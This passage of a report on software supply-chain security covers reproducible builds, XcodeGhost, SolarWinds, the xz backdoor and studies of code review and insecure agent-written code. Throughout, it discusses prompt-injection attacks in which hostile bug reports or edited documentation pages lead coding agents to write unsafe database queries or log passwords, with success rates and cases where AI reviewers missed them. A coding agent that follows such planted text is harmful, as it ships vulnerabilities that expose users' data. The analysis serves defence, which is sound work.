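Small accidental differences, especially dates and folder names stored in the output, often prevent an exact match. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, has removed most of them. In May 2026, Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages for standard PC processors were reproducible in the version then under development, and 95.6% in the current release. Debian's release managers announced in *bits from the release team* (2026) that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". New packages that fail the reproducibility test can no longer enter the next release, nor can updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible. Packages that already fail can stay for now, and Paul Gevers of the release team wrote in *Re: bits from the release team* (2026) that there would be exceptions.

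Other collections are further behind. The July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that promotes this work, summarises a study of 12,180 popular releases on PyPI. Two rebuilding tools produced exact copies of the published packages only 15.4% and 19.1% of the time. When the researchers ignored differences that did not affect equivalence, 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds made from equivalent source matched.

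Builds can also stop being reproducible over time. Another study tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, had previously reproduced. It could still build 83% of them, and 94% of those matched, so about 78% passed overall. Most build failures came from missing dependencies.

Thompson's attack can survive a reproducible build, because everyone who uses the same compromised compiler gets the same compromised program. Bootstrappable builds address this problem by starting from a program small enough for a person to inspect and building every later tool from source.

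The Guix project's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) describes how developers built more than 22,000 packages for Guix, another version of Linux, starting from a 357-byte program. That program turns pairs of typed digits into bytes. Developers use it to build slightly more capable tools, then a simple C compiler, and eventually GCC. The process still needed a separate 25-megabyte program to run the first builds, and at the time it worked only on Intel-type processors.

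Neither kind of build would fix the customer lookup. As Levsen points out, insecure software remains insecure even when it is built reproducibly. The unsafe query is in the source, so every rebuild would contain it.

### XcodeGhost

In 2015, attackers reached large numbers of phone users through tampered copies of Xcode, the software that developers use to build apps for Apple devices. Someone had posted the copies on Chinese websites, and developers who downloaded them unknowingly built malicious code into their apps. The security company Palo Alto Networks suggested that slow connections in China had led developers to look for local copies instead of downloading Xcode from Apple.

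Researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, identified the problem, which became known as XcodeGhost. Some of the infected apps had reached Apple's App Store. Apple initially acknowledged 25, while the security company FireEye counted more than 4,000.

Reviewing an app's source would not have revealed the malicious code, because the altered Xcode added it during the build. XcodeGhost was simpler than Thompson's attack. Developers kept using the copy of Xcode they had downloaded, so the attack didn't need to survive a rebuild of Xcode from clean source. They could remove the infection by installing Apple's version and rebuilding their apps.

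Like XcodeGhost, the tampered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace reached developers through a tool they trusted. XcodeGhost also infected the software that developers built with it, but Cursor did not report any such infection from the extension.

### How coding agents differ from compilers

A coding agent, like a compiler, stands between what a programmer intends and what users run, and the programmer may trust a result that doesn't match the request.

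But the agent's flaw is visible in the source, so Thompson's warning that no amount of source review could catch the compromised compiler doesn't apply to an unsafe query in a patch. Review can still fail, as the screening tools in Trad's experiment often did.

Wheeler describes a 2003 attempt to add a back door to Linux with two lines of source designed to look legitimate. The project's version-tracking tools flagged a discrepancy, so developers examined the lines and recognised the attack. A patch from a hijacked coding agent might not trigger that kind of warning, because it would arrive through the project's normal process.

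An agent's flaw doesn't need to reproduce itself either. Thompson had to make the compiler restore the attack because the source was clean. Once a project accepts a flawed patch, the flaw stays in the source and every later build includes it. An agent could also spread the flaw by copying existing code into a new feature. The closest parallel to Thompson's third stage may be an attack that changes an agent's instruction files to affect later sessions, but people can inspect those files too.

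Agents' output also varies between runs, whereas a compiler can usually be made to give the same output each time. An agent may write different code, or resist an attack on one run and follow it on the next, as Claude Code did with one of Forever Security's planted files. A clean second run therefore doesn't show that the first was safe.

### Could a second agent check the first?

Wheeler's method doesn't carry over to agents, partly because they vary between runs. Even a perfectly repeatable agent would not satisfy the method's other assumptions.

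A and T can check each other because A's source specifies exactly how A should behave. A request such as "Add a customer lookup" leaves more open, so two good programmers could organise the code differently, use different names and handle a missing customer in different ways. The method also relies on T to build a fresh copy of A for use in the second step. Nobody can build a fresh copy of a coding agent from the user's request, so that step can't be carried out.

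Two agents may also fail together because they can read the same poisoned page, whereas an attacker who has compromised A must compromise T separately. In Trad's experiment, 206 of the 750 altered bug reports worked on all three models, compared with about 103 expected if each model had failed independently at its average rate. Some reports may have worked more often because their bugs were easier to fix, but a second agent would still have repeated the first one's flaw in those cases.

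In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written to the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict. Wheeler argues that this doesn't undermine diverse double-compiling, since two compilers are extremely unlikely to contain the same self-preserving attack by accident. The result is more worrying for coding agents, because agents write separate programs for the same request and can make the same ordinary security mistakes.

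Comparing patches could still help if the second agent worked without the suspect text. In the customer lookup case, that agent could use the database library's source code instead of the edited documentation page. A developer could then run both versions on the same inputs, including names with apostrophes. The name O'Brien might break the unsafe query but work in the other version, which would give the developer a reason to look more closely.

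The developer would have to compare more than the two versions' on-screen output, because writing a password to a log, the flaw Peng's group produced most often, might not change it. Sound patches would also differ in harmless ways, so someone would have to decide which differences mattered. Even if the two versions behaved alike, both could be vulnerable.

Bug reports are harder to handle this way because the second agent needs to know what to fix. A developer could write a short description of the bug and give the second agent only that, but would have to understand the report well enough to leave out the harmful request.

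## SolarWinds and xz: malicious code released through trusted channels

Thompson showed that a program can be compromised while its source code stays clean. In December 2020, the Texas software company SolarWinds learned that it had been sending its customers such a program, with a valid signature. In 2024, an attacker released a back door in xz Utils, a set of free compression tools that most Linux systems include. The attacker added a file that was missing from the public source to the official release, which also had a valid signature.

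### SolarWinds: clean source, tampered build

SolarWinds sells Orion, software that organisations use to monitor and manage their networks. Intruders were inside the company's systems as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The US government later identified the intruders as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

Nobody has established how the intruders got into SolarWinds. The company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* lists three likely routes: an unknown flaw in another company's product, password guessing, or tricking an employee. The intruders had access to email and development systems for at least nine months before they first altered Orion, in October 2019. They added harmless code to one version to see whether it would reach the finished product, and it did. They began inserting the back door on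 20 February 2020, according to SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*, and it went out in versions released between March and June.

The attackers inserted their code during the build and never changed SolarWinds' source repository. *SUNSPOT*, CrowdStrike's report on its investigation, describes a program on the build server that waited for Orion to start compiling, replaced one source file with a malicious version, and then restored the original. The program also checked that the replacement wouldn't break the build, since a failed build would have sent developers looking for the cause. SolarWinds then signed the result and offered it to customers as a normal update.

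Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but far fewer were hacked. Some never installed it, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the back door couldn't contact the attackers. SolarWinds estimates from a sample of network records that the attackers communicated with servers at fewer than 100 customers.

Other counts are similar. Kevin Mandia, who ran the security company FireEye, told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021) that Microsoft had identified about 60 victims and the government about 100. CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), issued with the FBI and two intelligence bodies, said that investigators had so far identified fewer than ten US government agencies among the victims. These totals may include organisations that the attackers entered another way, because investigators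 had also found victims who didn't use SolarWinds software.

FireEye discovered the back door while investigating its own break-in. In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone to receive login codes, which the employee hadn't done. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, says that more than 100 staff worked on the case and followed almost every other lead before they took apart the company's SolarWinds software. The SolarWinds update contained 18,000 files and over a million lines of low-level code. FireEye told SolarWinds on 12 December and published its findings the next day, about nine months after the first tampered release.

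Others had come close to finding the back door. Palo Alto Networks blocked a malicious program on its own Orion server on 5 October and told SolarWinds, but thought it was an isolated incident. SolarWinds later found two customer support cases that may have been related. It had not identified the back door when it investigated either one.

An independent rebuild from the repository could have exposed the tampering much earlier. In the Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* (2021), Wheeler calls verified reproducible builds the only strong countermeasure to this kind of attack that he knows of. But Orion's source is private, so outsiders would have needed SolarWinds' help to do the check.

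SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments, each with its own credentials, and comparing the results. An attacker would now have to compromise all three in the same way. For open-source packages, Google (2025) offers OSS Rebuild, which organisations can run themselves to rebuild packages and sign a record of how they did it.

### xz: a trusted contributor and an altered archive

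Lasse Collin had maintained xz for years as an unpaid hobby. On 29 October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, followed by others that still look fine in hindsight. From April 2022, several people unknown to the project complained on its mailing list about slow progress, and some pressed Collin to hand over control. Their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, and *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes these people as likely fakes, created to get Jia Tan more power. By 30 December 2022, Jia Tan could change the repository directly, and in March 2023 published a release for the first time.

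Being a maintainer also gave Jia Tan influence outside the project. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jia Tan asked Google's free testing service for open-source software to stop testing a feature that the back door would later need. A bot labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a recognised maintainer, and the service quickly accepted it.

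The back door had two parts. On 23 February 2024, Jia Tan added malicious code to the public repository, hidden in files that looked like test data. The files did nothing without a script that was only in the source archives Jia Tan prepared for release. When a Linux distribution (a packaged version of Linux) built xz from one of those archives, the script put the hidden code into liblzma, the xz library that other programs use.

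Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Collin's account of the incident, confirms that Jia Tan created and signed the release archives and that the activating code was never in the repository. The source archives that GitHub generates from the repository lacked the script, so anyone who compared the two kinds of archive could have seen the extra file. But release archives often contain legitimate files that the repository lacks, so an extra file alone wasn't suspicious.

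The affected versions of xz were 5.6.0, released on 24 February, and 5.6.1, released on 9 March. On some distributions, OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to servers remotely, loads liblzma. On those servers, someone with the attacker's private key could have run any command without logging in.

Most of the exposed systems were test versions or ones that take new software quickly:

- Debian's testing, unstable and experimental versions contained compromised packages, but no stable version was known to be affected, as Bonaccorso (2024) reported in Debian's advisory *xz-utils security update*.
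- Fedora's development version, Rawhide, received the affected releases, according to Red Hat's *Urgent security alert Fedora 41 and Rawhide users* (2024). So did the Fedora 40 beta, although Red Hat believed the malicious code had not taken effect there. Red Hat's commercial Linux was unaffected.
- Kali Linux and two openSUSE versions, Tumbleweed and MicroOS, also appear in RH-ISAC's *Red Hat Warns of Urgent XZ Tools Vulnerability, Impacts Major Linux Distros*.

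Andres Freund found the back door in xz because it slowed remote logins. On machines running Debian's unstable version, logins were using too much processing power, and a failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, posted on 29 March 2024, Freund (2024) writes "I am *not* a security researcher" and says the first suspicion was that someone had compromised Debian's own package.

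The public warning came 34 days after the first malicious release. The Valgrind errors had started appearing in Red Hat's distributions on 4 March, but Jia Tan supplied a supposed fix along with a revised back door. If the back door had run faster and caused no errors, it might have reached stable versions used on far more servers.

Debian went back to an older version, and another distribution, Arch Linux, switched to building xz directly from the repository. Collin published clean releases on 29 May.

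A sandbox could have helped here, though not the kind that protects a programmer's laptop. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) divides the build into phases and isolates them from each other, and shows that this keeps the back door out of liblzma, although the test files would still contain malicious code.

### What a valid signature shows

A person signs a file with a private key that only they should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that a holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

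The signature on the SolarWinds update was genuine, because the company's usual process signed the update after the attackers had tampered with it. Jia Tan's signature on the xz releases was also genuine, and by then Jia Tan was a maintainer with authority to publish them. A customer or distribution that checked either signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from the expected source.

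Signatures do help against an attacker who replaces a file after the developers have signed it. In 2010 and 2011, attackers broke into the servers that distributed two file-transfer programs, vsFTPd and ProFTPD, and replaced the releases with versions containing back doors (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, *Not In My Git Yard*, 2026). A user who checked a signature could have detected the change, unless the attackers also had the signing key.

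Signatures also helped with the clean-up at xz. Collin could say that he had created every archive he signed, which separated those releases from Jia Tan's.

In the customer lookup example, the firm's signature would correctly show that the application came from the firm, but not whether the database query was safe or that the agent had read an edited documentation page before writing it.

### Where each attack entered

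| Stage | SolarWinds | xz | Flaw written by a manipulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Unaffected | Corrupted: a maintainer added hidden code | Corrupted: the agent wrote a flaw after reading an outsider's text |
| Review | Unaffected, with nothing to find in the repository | Failed: the attacker could approve changes | Fails if nobody recognises the flaw |
| Build | Corrupted: a program swapped in malicious source | Corrupted: a script in the archive activated the hidden code | Works as designed and compiles the flaw |
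| Signing | Worked as designed on a tampered program | Worked as designed on a tampered archive | Works as designed on a flawed program |
| Distribution | Worked as designed | Worked as designed | Works as designed |
| Installation | Worked as designed | Worked as designed | Works as designed |
| Check that would have shown the difference | A rebuild from the repository on a clean machine | A comparison of the archive with the repository, or a build from the repository | A security review, or a test with hostile input |

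Rebuilding from the repository would have produced a clean program in both historical cases. It would have left out the back door at SolarWinds, and at xz it would have left the hidden code inactive. (Rebuilding xz from the tampered archive wouldn't have helped, since every copy would have contained the same back door.)

The agent's flaw is already in the repository, so it stays in every later build and signed release. The firm also has no clean copy to compare with, unless it goes back to a version from before the feature existed.

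An earlier change by Jia Tan is closer to the agent case. In November 2021, Jia Tan replaced a function in another project, libarchive, with a less secure one, and the project approved the change without noticing anything suspicious. Lins and colleagues say it is unclear whether this change was related to the xz attack. It would be just as hard to tell whether an unsafe query in an agent's patch was malicious or a mistake.

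Lily, a tool built by Kokkonis and colleagues, looks for back doors by running a new version of a program and the previous one on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. It raises an alarm if the new version makes an unusual combination of requests to the operating system that the old version doesn't make on the same input. In tests on 13 open-source projects, it detected on average 90% of back doors in individual changes and 83% in full releases. It wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases.

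Lily might have stopped the vsFTPd and ProFTPD attacks, but it would probably miss the unsafe customer lookup. A back door that gives an attacker control of a server has to do something the program doesn't normally do, such as start a command line. The unsafe lookup sends a query to the database, as a safe one would, and only the query's text differs.

Language models can also compare compiled programs. In *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5 summarised the differences between the compromised version of liblzma and an earlier one, and correctly judged the compromised version malicious. GPT-5 mini judged it benign from its own summaries but recognised the attack from GPT-5's. This was only one case, and it was famous well before GPT-5 came out, so the models may have learned about it in training.

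### The attacker's cost, access and time

| | SolarWinds | xz | Manipulated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needed | The company's internal network and build server | Authority to change the repository and publish releases | Somewhere to put text that the agent will read |
| Time from first known step to malicious release | About 14 months | About 28 months | Unknown |
| People involved | At least 1,000 engineers, by Microsoft's estimate | Unknown | Possibly one |
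| Time from release to public discovery | About 9 months | 34 days | Unknown |
| Who could use the weakness | The attackers | Whoever held the private key | Anyone who found it |

The estimate of 1,000 engineers comes from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who told the Senate committee that the company had worked backwards from the engineering steps it could see. It covers the whole operation, including the break-ins at individual customers, so it is a poor guide to how much work it took to tamper with the build. For xz, the number of attackers is uncertain, because one person could have used all the names. Jia Tan may also have worked on other things during those 28 months.

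A hostile bug report seems to take much less effort than either operation. In the experiments by Peng's group, about 41% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt, and the attacker had no access to the project. Jia Tan took 14 months to get permission to change xz directly. Someone who files a bug report doesn't need that permission if the project's own agent writes and submits the code.

But the experiments stopped before human review, release and exploitation, all of which make a real attack harder. Suppose 40% of attempts produce a vulnerable patch and reviewers accept one in ten of those (an invented figure). The attacker would then need about 25 attempts for each accepted flaw, and a project that received 25 strange bug reports might well notice. Attempts through a web page would be less conspicuous, but the attacker would have to wait for an agent to read it.

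The attacker would usually gain less, too. The SolarWinds update offered a way into thousands of networks, and the xz back door could have given access to a large share of the world's Linux servers. An unsafe query in one firm's application would usually expose far fewer systems, and the attacker couldn't stop other people from exploiting the same flaw. To reach nearly as many systems as the earlier attacks, an attacker would have to get a flaw into a widely used library, where more people are likely to examine the code.

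Low-effort attacks on source code have failed before. In 2021, attackers broke into the server that held the source code of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and added a back door directly. Developers caught it before any official release. Anyone who read that code could see it was malicious, which is not true of an unsafe database query.

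## Code review: how often people and tools find vulnerabilities

The companies that make coding agents rely on their users to catch vulnerabilities, such as unsafe database queries, before the code ships. This protection depends on how often reviewers notice vulnerabilities, which researchers have measured by giving people code with known flaws to review.

### Experiments with known flaws

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application for security by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three kinds: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, and cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send commands to another site. None of them found all seven vulnerabilities. More experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also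 tended to report more false ones.

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, cite that group's view that manual review can be impractical because it takes several reviewers to find a vulnerability. In their own experiment, they tested whether it matters what a reviewer is looking for. They gave 150 people, most of them software engineers, 160 lines of Java code that registered new users of a website. The code had two vulnerabilities. It wrote users' account details to a log when a database error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break quickly.

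The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. They gave one group no special instructions and asked the other three to focus on security. Of those three, one also received a general checklist with 22 items, and another received a shorter checklist with seven items that all applied to this code.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logging flaw | Found the weak password protection |
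|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, short checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Braz and colleagues found that reviewers who were asked for a security review, without a checklist, detected 54% of the flaws, compared with 12% for reviewers given no instructions. They conclude that the request made people eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the detection rate was about 4.5 times as high. Adding a checklist made no significant difference.

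Reviewers without instructions often said they had been thinking about other things, such as the code's structure or readability. Three said that finding the password flaw wasn't their job. The only one who noticed the logging flaw worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive data in logs. It is worrying that the others missed it, because private data in a log was also the flaw that Peng's hostile bug reports produced most often.

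The participants were volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code on a website, and maintainers who know their own project may do better. Training probably helps too, since two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws. But even participants who knew to look for security problems missed nearly half of the flaws in a patch of only 160 lines.

### Approving a command and reviewing a patch

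Anthropic found that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, but this rate doesn't measure code review. For a permission request, the user sees the command and has to decide whether the agent may do something now, such as run it or contact a website, before the agent can continue. Reviewing a patch requires working out what the code will do later, with inputs that nobody has tried yet. A user who lets the agent edit a file may never read the edit.

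In some ways a patch is easier to judge. The reviewer can spend an afternoon on it, run it, or ask a colleague about it, and the patch doesn't reach customers until somebody merges it.

Most of the requests behind the 93% figure may have deserved approval, so it is not an error rate. The more useful finding is that users became less attentive, which Anthropic noticed within weeks of launching the product. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, although they also interrupted the agent more often. People who review many patches from agents could become less attentive in the same way, but Anthropic's data cover only permission requests.

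OpenAI's Codex alone opened more than 400,000 pull requests on GitHub within two months of its release, according to research summarised in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026).

### How maintainers treat agents' patches

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared pull requests made with Claude Code to ones that people wrote. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones, and took about as long to review each group. They merged more than half of each group without revision. When they rejected an agent's patch, it was usually because of the project's circumstances, such as somebody else having already made the change or the patch being too big, rather than a fault in the code.

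*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* lists some studies that found agents' patches larger than people's and others that found them smaller. Studies also disagree about acceptance rates. Many of them used the same collection of pull requests, AIDev, but selected different agents and projects from it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis which found that, among agents' changes, maintainers merged larger ones less often, whichever agent had written them.

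Reviewing an agent's code also seems to take more rounds of discussion. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But it cites other research showing that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review. Other AI agents do much of the reviewing that does take place, and the people involved often steer the agent instead of checking its code independently.

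None of these rates shows how many vulnerabilities get through. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, come closer. They selected 675 security-related pull requests by agents and ran the static analysis tool Semgrep on each project before and after the change. In 104 cases (15.4%), the patch introduced at least one new alert. Adding up their results for the five agents gives this breakdown:

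| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new alert |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Rejected | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

Of the patches they had decided on, maintainers merged 64% of those with new Semgrep alerts and 61% of those without. If they were filtering out the kinds of flaw that Semgrep recognises, they should have merged a clearly smaller share of the patches with alerts. They did reject the patch with the most alerts, which had 109. However, alerts can be false, and some maintainers may have correctly judged the code harmless.

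Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, studied 1,293 security-related pull requests from the same collection and found that maintainers were generally more cautious with them. Maintainers took longer over these pull requests and merged 58.6% of Claude Code's, compared with 73.6% of its other work. For Codex there was almost no difference. Rejection was more closely linked to how complicated and wordy a pull request was than to whether it mentioned a security topic, so cautious maintainers weren't necessarily looking for vulnerabilities.

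People who work directly with an assistant also miss flaws. In 14 coding sessions described in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), only two developers caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One saw that the AI's profile-update code took the user's identity from the request, which would have let anyone edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI about further security concerns, and its answer included one the developer hadn't considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

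### Insecure code with no attacker

Code review is less likely to keep vulnerabilities out when agents write them often, and on security-sensitive tasks agents write them most of the time. SusVibes, the benchmark in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has 186 such tasks. The agent that produced the most working code, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, completed 57% of them. Its code was both working and secure on only 11.8% of the tasks, so 79.3% of its working solutions were insecure.

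Zhao and colleagues built the tasks from changes in real projects where developers had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. They went back to the version before the fix, removed the whole affected feature, and asked the agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. One set of tests then checked whether the feature worked, and another, taken from the developers' fix, checked for the old vulnerability.

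Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SecureAgentBench*, tested agents on 105 tasks, mostly involving memory-handling errors. They reset each project to the last version before somebody introduced a vulnerability and asked the agent to make the same change. They then ran a program that crashes if the original flaw is present and used the scanner Semgrep to look for new flaws. The best of nine combinations of agent and model produced working, secure code for 15.2% of tasks. On average, about 70% of the working solutions had a confirmed or suspected security problem. The crash program confirmed the original flaw in 46% of working solutions. Semgrep raised a new alert in another 23%, which the researchers counted only as suspicious because scanners give false alarms.

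Some rates are much lower. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files whose authors credited an AI tool. In that analysis, 12.1% of the files had at least one detectable weakness, and the rates were highest in Python. Results in between are also common. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of an application from scratch. Attackers could exploit roughly half of the working programs.

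| Study | Code examined | What counted as insecure | Insecure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, agent with the most working code | Working features that people had once written insecurely | Failing a test for the old flaw | 79.3% |
| SecureAgentBench, average | Working changes where people had introduced a flaw | The old flaw or a new scanner alert | About 70% |
| BaxBench | Working programs written from scratch | A successful exploit | About 50% |
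| Rabbi and colleagues | Agents' security-related patches | A new scanner alert | 15.4% |
| AI-credited files on GitHub | Files in public projects | A detectable weakness | 12.1% |
| Peng and colleagues, Mini-SWE-Agent | Correct fixes for ordinary bugs | A model's judgement | 4.3% to 6.0% |

Most of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. SusVibes and SecureAgentBench are built from tasks where human developers had made a security mistake, so their rates describe difficult code, not everything an agent writes. Many files and ordinary bug fixes give an agent little opportunity to create a vulnerability. The benchmarks also run the code to check for a particular flaw, whereas a scanner recognises only certain patterns, so it misses some vulnerabilities and reports others that aren't real.

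Results also depend on whether a study counts individual requirements or whole applications. Amplifying, which benchmarks the choices agents make, tested applications from 12 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in April 2026. The applications met about 84% of its basic security requirements. An application with 25 independent requirements and an 84% chance of meeting each would meet all of them only about 1% of the time, so the 84% figure doesn't show that these applications were far more secure than the code tested in SusVibes.

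For a reviewer, the higher rates are the relevant ones whenever a patch touches logins, file uploads or database queries.

### Results from current models

Newer models have improved, but most of their working solutions to these tasks are still insecure. Endor Labs runs SusVibes tasks on commercial agents. In September 2026, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported the highest security score in those tests to that point. A few days later, Compagna (2026) added results for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares these results with those of earlier agents, including the April leader according to Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*.

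| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Insecure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 because it completed more tasks. Its working code was no more likely to be secure.

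These figures aren't directly comparable with Zhao's. Endor Labs tells agents to follow good security practice, leaves out tasks whose tests demand details nobody could reasonably guess, and gives no credit for solutions the agent remembered from training or looked up. Without that last rule, Opus 5's secure score would have been much higher, at 46.4%. An agent working on a firm's private code can't remember a published fix, so the lower figure is a better guide to how it would perform there.

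Better models don't necessarily make review cheaper. In *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, Haynes (2026) points out that nobody can tell which patches are secure without reading all of them. Haynes estimates that reviewing Fable 5.1's output for 200 tasks costs roughly $7,800, or $39 per task, compared with a little over $3 per task for the agent to write the code. The estimate comes from Endor Labs, which sells security products and benefits from this argument, but review would still cost more than writing the code even if the estimate were several times too high.

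### Scanners and AI reviewers

If people can't read everything carefully, tools might do some of the review. Static analysis takes little enough computing time to run on every patch, and Rabbi's results suggest that this would draw attention to problems that maintainers now merge. Semgrep raised alerts on about one in seven merged patches. The most common alerts overall were for text-matching rules that a crafted input can make very slow, commands built from untrusted text, and access to files outside the intended folder.

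A patch without alerts may still be unsafe. Semgrep missed most of the vulnerable patches that agents wrote from hostile bug reports. Some alerts are also not worth acting on, and a team that sees many false alerts may start to dismiss them all.

Unlike scanners, AI reviewers can consider what a change is for. *The End of Code Review*, a 2026 position paper, even argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. The evidence so far is thin. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites a study in which AI reviewers' comments on agents' patches focused more on style than on deeper concerns. In Trad's experiments with hostile bug reports, the best combined check still missed many attacks. Few false-alarm rates have been published for ordinary agent-written patches, so it is hard to estimate how much work an AI reviewer would save.

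Current models might do better at code review than those in the published tests, but their improvement at writing secure code doesn't prove it, because finding a flaw in existing code is a different task. A model that missed a risk while writing a feature could also miss it when reviewing the code, so a firm would need to test its reviewer on realistic patches, both safe and unsafe.

### Telling a planted flaw from a mistake

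Agents make the same mistakes on their own that attackers try to get them to make. In Rabbi's data, the most common alerts in Claude Code's merged patches were about sensitive information in logs, and the most common in Codex's were about file access outside the intended folder. In the experiments with hostile bug reports, attackers tried to get agents to introduce both kinds of flaw. A reviewer who finds one in a patch therefore has no particular reason to suspect an attacker.

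Reviewers seldom decide whether to trust human contributors' work from the code alone, either. In 2020, University of Minnesota researchers sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel. None reached the main version, but in 2021 the kernel's developers stopped accepting the university's work and re-reviewed all its earlier contributions, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*.

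Telling whether a flaw was planted is harder when an agent wrote the code, because the agent has no motive of its own for anyone to investigate and may be acting on someone else's. Suspicious details don't help much if attacks are rare. Suppose again that a project has 500 accidental vulnerabilities and 4 planted ones. A clue that is ten times as common in planted flaws as in accidental ones would raise the chance that a particular flaw was planted from just under 1% to about 7%.

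A reviewer deciding whether to merge doesn't need to know whether the vulnerable lookup query came from an outsider or from the model's own habits. It exposes the same customer records either way, and the same parameterised query fixes it. Ignoring the origin also avoids the mistake some AI judges made in Trad's experiment, where they let dangerous code through because they saw no sign of malice.

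Whether a flaw was planted or accidental affects how well review works. An attacker can choose the kind of flaw that reviewers are worst at finding. When nobody had asked them to think about security, Braz's reviewers were far worse at noticing the logging flaw than the weak password protection. An attacker can also keep trying and adapt to the reviewer. A detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes may therefore overstate how often review catches planted flaws.

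The right response to a flaw depends on its cause. An isolated mistake only needs to be fixed, but if a poisoned page led the agent to write the flaw, the firm also has to find the agent's other patches based on that page and warn anyone else who uses it. Reviewers usually can't tell which happened, so it makes sense to search for similar code after finding any serious vulnerability in an agent's patch.

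### Practices with evidence behind them

Asking reviewers to look specifically for security problems has the best evidence behind it. Braz and colleagues assigned this instruction at random and found a large effect, and it takes only a sentence to add. They also describe earlier research on 40 students who wrote code for storing passwords. None of the students whose task didn't mention security stored the passwords safely, while 12 of those given explicit security instructions achieved at least some protection.

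The same request does less for agents. In *SecureAgentBench*, a security reminder left the number of secure solutions unchanged at 16, and more attempts failed. Hints about the likely flaw helped only slightly in SusVibes. However, *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* cites 360 controlled runs in which light changes to the prompt were the most effective measure tested. Those agents were building applications, which may give them more freedom to choose a safe design than changing a large existing project does.

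The evidence for checklists is weaker. In Braz's experiment, they did not significantly improve results once reviewers knew to look for security problems. Another study found that outside researchers were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability if developers hadn't followed OWASP's checklist while writing the code, but teams that complete checklists may be more careful in other ways.

A second reviewer should help. If each reviewer has a 46% chance of noticing the logging flaw, two working independently would catch it 71% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because reviewers often miss the same flaws. The second reviewer is likely to be most useful if they have security training that the first lacks.

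Security tests depend less on a reviewer's attention. SusVibes shows that the tests developers write when they fix a vulnerability can catch an agent repeating the mistake, even when all the ordinary tests pass. A project can keep such tests and run them in CI on every patch. However, they won't find new kinds of flaws, which agents may also introduce. In SecureAgentBench, more than 20% of the working solutions triggered alerts for possible vulnerabilities that the original developers hadn't introduced.

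Many teams also ask for smaller patches, which give reviewers less to read and which maintainers are more willing to merge. However, the pull-request studies measured acceptance, not whether reviewers found more of the vulnerabilities.

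## Codex and Claude Code: what network isolation prevents

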